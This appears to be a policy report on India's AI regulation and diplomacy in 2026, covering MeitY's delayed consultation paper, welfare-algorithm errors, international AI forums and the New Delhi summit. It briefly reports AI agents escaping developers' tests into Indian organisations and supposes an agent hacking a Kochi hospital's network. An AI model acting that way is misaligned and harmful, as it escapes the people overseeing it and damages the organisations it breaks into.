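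On 8 October, four days after the experts' statements appeared, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, which he said would form the basis for AI regulations. The subjects were to include deepfakes, skills and making sure that nobody is left behind, but safety was to be the most important. Aryan also reported plans to add 10,000 AI processors and to choose a list of companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments.

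Those plans raise a question about who should enforce a law, because MeitY would be regulating the industry while also paying for its computing power and helping it find customers. An official who had spent the year promoting an Indian model might hesitate to delay its release. The independent regulator that Padmanabhuni demands would address this conflict, provided it had its own budget and ministers could not easily remove its head.

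Vaishnaw went further on 23 October. He told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, and that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their use. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He said the consultation paper would come in "the coming weeks" but gave no date.

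EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not explain why the government had changed its mind. Krishnan's remarks show that the change had begun by early July, so neither the Accord nor the October call can have started it. CERT-In warned about AI agents inside Indian organisations on 15 October, between Vaishnaw's two speeches. The warning may have hardened his position, though the timing alone cannot prove that.

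The 30 days ended on 7 November, and MeitY had still not published the consultation paper by 6 December. That day, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption.

The explanation is partly reasonable. Encryption protects bank transfers, passwords and government records, so if AI were making it easier to break, a paper mostly about deepfakes and chatbots would miss something important. Covering that risk would be worth a few weeks of rewriting. But developers will keep releasing more capable models, and the same reason could justify another delay every few months. A consultation paper also commits the government to very little, so MeitY could publish its questions now and add a chapter on encryption later.

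Even if the paper came out promptly, it would be an early step. A government committee began work on India's data protection law in 2017, and Parliament passed the law in August 2023. MeitY issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies up to eighteen months to meet the main duties. If an AI law took as long, it would start to bind companies around 2036.

The government can do some things sooner, without a new act of Parliament. MeitY wrote binding rules on synthetic media under the existing Information Technology Act, and CERT-In and the RBI can already issue directions. If a government department buys an AI system from one of the companies on Vaishnaw's planned list, the contract can also require tests in local languages and prompt reports of failures. A court could enforce the terms of that contract, but the terms would protect only people who deal with the government's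 own systems.

### A law that binds the state

Pattanaik's proposal for the law begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. Telangana's Samagra Vedika computer system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials accepted the result, and no law required them to review it. Thousands of families lost their benefits through the same system and had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify.

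Pattanaik wants India to adopt the EU's risk tiers and to hold government departments to the same standard as businesses. He observed that almost all of India's existing measures target platforms and private companies. They also rest mostly on rules that MeitY made without a vote in Parliament, which makes them easy to issue and just as easy to reverse. He cites the March 2024 permission requirement as his example.

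A state government could object that it uses such systems to keep ineligible people off its lists, and that having an official check every case would bring back delays and bribery. The objection has some merit for new applications, which can number in the millions, but much less for removing families that already receive food. Most people covered by the national food law get 5 kilograms of grain a month, so if an official takes a month to check a family of four, the state risks giving 20 kilograms to an ineligible family. If the system is wrong and nobody checks, an eligible family loses that food. Officials would also have to check only the families the system flagged.

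Persuading the government to bind itself may be harder than answering the objection. The data protection act lets the central government exempt its agencies on grounds such as security and public order, and the ministry that wrote that act would probably draft the AI law too. A similar exemption in the AI law might be defensible for an intelligence agency but would make no sense for a food department.

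The definition of AI would also matter. A program that matches names across databases might not count as AI under a law written with chatbots in mind, and a department could avoid its duties by calling the program a database. Parliament could prevent this by requiring a human check before any automated system takes away a benefit, whether or not it counts as AI.

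## India's place in international talks on AI safety

On 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission and a joint secretary at MeitY, raised concerns about the rules other countries might write. Speaking at the India Mobile Congress, a technology trade fair in New Delhi, he said it was very important for India and other countries to be "part of this consultation process through which the regulations come up", according to Business Standard. The next day, his minister, Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on India's own rules.

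Shrivastava was responding to Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Xi and Trump had agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round planned for November. Neither step amounts to regulation, so he was objecting to regulation that did not yet exist.

India has some reason to object early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised only five countries as nuclear powers, and India refused to sign it. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, it struggled to buy reactors and fuel abroad until supplier countries granted it an exemption in 2008.

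Shrivastava spoke of a dire need for regulation and guardrails but committed the government to very little. He did not name a forum, propose a rule or say that India would accept whatever the talks produced. His most concrete plan was a domestic one, for the Mission to add to its 13 safety projects once the government had formally constituted the IndiaAI Safety Institute. That suggests the Institute did not yet formally exist in October.

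### The forums and India's standing in them

Velamakanni wanted India to work through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), where its standing is strong. India helped found the partnership in 2020, hosted its summit in December 2023 and chaired it in 2024. That year GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's 2019 principles were the first agreement specifically on AI by an intergovernmental body, as Lele and Pradhan (2026) noted in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. India does not belong to the OECD but takes part in the merged partnership on equal terms with OECD countries.

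GPAI does not include China and cannot make binding rules. It could still help India with incident reporting, because the OECD has published a common framework for describing AI incidents. If India's planned database used the same categories, an analyst could compare a diagnostic tool's errors in Pune with its errors in Lyon.

The United Nations has the widest membership of the forums where countries discuss AI safety. Its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, led India's delegation. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported that he wanted AI governance to preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He added that countries of the Global South would have to close large gaps in capacity before they could participate meaningfully.

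The minister also called the dialogue a deciding forum, which overstates its powers. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views there, and the chairs summarise the discussion. Delegates received the first assessment of AI's capabilities and risks by an independent scientific panel, according to *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The assessment could be useful to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

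India does not belong to the network of national AI safety institutes, the most technical of these forums. Its ten members are the United States and the nine that ran the joint language tests. They now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain is coordinating it in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that the members would meet at India's summit in New Delhi.

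Kenya's membership shows that a country can join the network without having a frontier AI developer. India's lack of a formally established institute is a more likely obstacle, although the network has not explained India's absence. The members agree that tests should cover different languages and cultures, and India could contribute more to this than most. Britain plans to turn the members' conclusions into detailed guidance on testing, so if India joins after that, its testers will have to work with methods that others chose.

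India has also stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (The Week, 2026) suggested that security concerns and India's alignments might explain the decision, and warned that India risked isolation as it prepared to host the BRICS group of emerging economies. "Isolation" seems too strong for a country with a seat in GPAI and at the UN, but India may find it harder to speak for the Global South as a whole because many BRICS members have joined the Chinese body.

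### What the New Delhi summit agreed

The AI Impact Summit of 16 to 21 February 2026 gave India more influence over an international text on AI than ever before. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first held in the Global South. Singh et al. counted how often each summit's declaration referred to AI safety.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Who endorsed the declaration |
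|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU, including India, China and the United States |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU, without India or China |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain |

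The total for the New Delhi Declaration is the official count of 24 February, reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Singh et al. give a slightly higher figure.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI". The passage recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while serving the public interest. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not ask governments to test models or report incidents.

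Word counts are a crude measure, and Bletchley's fifteen references to safety were not binding either. But "security" usually means protecting a system against attackers, while "safety" also covers harm a system causes without an attacker. In 2026, AI agents got out of developers' tests and into Indian organisations without anyone directing them to. A text about security alone could easily miss such cases.

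India kept some focus on AI safety at the summit. According to Singh et al., a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of testing tools for developing countries. The declaration endorses what appears to be the same idea under the name Trusted AI Commons. The declaration's wording on security had changed before the summit opened. A revised draft that officials circulated to EU governments on 10 February already contains the final passage word for word (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

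Singh et al. saw the long list of endorsers as evidence that India could balance very different approaches to AI. The United States and Britain had both refused to endorse the Paris text, so winning them back was a diplomatic achievement, but it probably required a text with few demands. The United States endorsed that text while continuing to oppose global governance of AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight in his speech at the summit.

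### The companies' commitments and the critics

Thirteen developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which later signed the Accord, and several Indian companies. One of the Indian companies was Gnani.ai, according to The Asia Group, so Ganesh Gopalan's company had already signed a joint pledge with foreign rivals before he asked for common rules in October.

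The companies promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, so that researchers and officials can study the effects on jobs and productivity. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind in 2025, so this was a small concession for them. The companies also promised to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, which is more valuable to India and goes beyond the Accord. But Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, and Singh et al. mention no list of languages, deadline or outside check. Without these, a company could test only in Hindi and still claim to have kept the promise.

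Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about such risks, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

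Brakel's criticism fits the documents better, and little since February supports Russell's hope. The declaration also avoided the subject of concentrated computing power, although Nolan said the United States and China together account for about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, told TIME that full consensus on governing AI was "a far cry from reality". The summit's organisers could reasonably reply that they had wanted to discuss what AI could do for farmers and patients, which earlier summits had neglected. But a hospital that adopts AI because of such a summit still needs to know whether the model is safe.

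India returned to some of the missing subjects in the following months. On 17 June, as a guest at the G7 summit in Evian, France, Modi called for global AI standards and raised child safety, as IANS reported in *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit* (2026). The most prominent safety agreements since then, the Accord and the channel between Washington and Beijing, were unconnected to the New Delhi process.

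Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh et al. suggested that it could open discussions on a shared testing institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly. India would then not need to build every test itself, but the institution would still need developers to hand over their models. A government that rejects global oversight is unlikely to make them do so.

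### Would a domestic framework help India bargain?

Velamakanni argues that a domestic commitment can help build a global understanding. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article published in the Hindustan Times shortly before the Accord, similarly urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that would set an example for other emerging economies. Neither Velamakanni nor the article explains why a powerful country would give India anything in return.

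A domestic law might strengthen India's position in international talks by creating a requirement that India could offer to waive. Suppose Indian law required every large developer to pay for an external audit before selling its model in India. India could then agree to accept an American audit instead, if the developer shared the results and the US government passed on warnings about incidents affecting Indian systems. The developer would avoid a second audit, and India would get information it cannot obtain now. A voluntary commitment among Indian companies would be much less effective, because American developers could ignore it.

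India could also trade evidence about AI models. If it had tested the leading models in 22 languages, it would know things about them that the US and Chinese governments probably would not. MeitY has a test suite and there are Indian datasets on bias, so Mayank Vatsa's complaint in Business Standard that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" is too harsh. But MeitY's first results are too limited to impress another government.

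The opposing view is that separate national frameworks would be expensive and would still miss the most dangerous problems. If ten countries each required their own audit at 50,000 dollars, a startup with annual sales of 2 million dollars would spend a quarter of that on audits. The same amount would be negligible for Google. Many of Nasscom's members sell abroad, so they would suffer if other countries followed India's example and wrote incompatible rules.

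According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a key test of the network of safety institutes was whether its members' frameworks could work together despite their differences. Carnegie also expected an Indian institute to make it easier for companies to work across markets.

National rules are also weak against risks that cross borders. A California developer that sells nothing in India has little reason to obey an Indian reporting duty, even if its AI agent hacks into a hospital's network in Kochi. Indian police could investigate, but they could not inspect the developer's computers without American help. Similar laws in other countries would not solve this, because the evidence and the people responsible would still be in the United States.

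Chemical safety testing is one possible model for combining national rules with common ones. Under an OECD system, governments accept each other's laboratory data on the safety of products such as pesticides, as long as the laboratories follow common standards and a national authority inspects them. India became a full participant in 2011 without joining the OECD. An Indian laboratory can therefore test a pesticide once and send the data to regulators in Germany and Japan, who each decide whether to allow the product.

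India needed its own inspection authority before other governments would accept its laboratories' pesticide data. This supports Velamakanni's case for putting domestic work before an international arrangement. It also answers much of the objection about cost, if India writes its rules with common standards in mind. India could use the same tests as other countries to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and add its own test for caste bias. AI is harder to test than pesticides because testers do not yet agree on the methods, and a result may be out of date once the developer updates the model.

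### What India can offer and what it lacks

India's largest asset is its market. Millions of Indians use ChatGPT, and Anthropic said in February that India had become its second-largest market, according to Nolan. The Grok case suggests that companies will act quickly to protect such a market.

The market is harder to use as a threat in negotiations. Many Indian users pay little or nothing, and OpenAI offered a year of one of its paid plans free in India from November 2025. The company evidently wants these users, but it would lose less revenue from a ban than one might expect from their number. A ban would also immediately hurt Indian students and businesses. The government can more credibly threaten narrow measures, such as excluding a developer from public contracts until it shares its test results.

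India's engineers are another asset. Nasscom estimated the technology industry's workforce at 5.8 million in 2025, and Anthropic has opened an office in Bengaluru. A government cannot withhold engineers as it might withhold a mineral, because they choose their own employers, but it could hire some of them. Having a few dozen good testers at the IndiaAI Safety Institute would probably strengthen India's position more than citing the size of the workforce again.

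Investment also gives India some weight, though less than it first appears. Vaishnaw expected more than 200 billion dollars of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, have together pledged 210 billion dollars, but Reliance's pledge is spread over seven years and Adani's runs to 2035. Singh et al. put American spending on AI data centres at 400 billion dollars in 2025 alone. They also noted that India generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has only about 3 per cent of its data centre capacity.

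India's main weakness is that it depends on technology that others can withdraw. At the summit, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He sells an alternative to American models, but the US order against Anthropic four months later supported his argument. The order made no exception for India, which had joined Pax Silica during the summit, or for any other partner.

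Washington can also put pressure on India through trade. In April 2025, while negotiating with the Trump administration over tariffs, India abolished a 6 per cent tax on online advertising bought from foreign companies. An audit requirement that fell mainly on American developers could meet similar resistance. India would have a better chance of keeping it if the EU, Japan and other countries asked for the same information.

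In his essay for Singh et al., Konark Bhandari warned that India's negotiating terms may worsen as frontier AI grows. He wanted India to look for bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing the ordinary processors that data centres use alongside specialised AI chips. Foreign data centre owners who depended on Indian factories would have a reason to listen to India. But those factories will take years to build, and other countries can package chips too. The government could set up its safety institute and apply to join the network much sooner, ideally before the Geneva summit.
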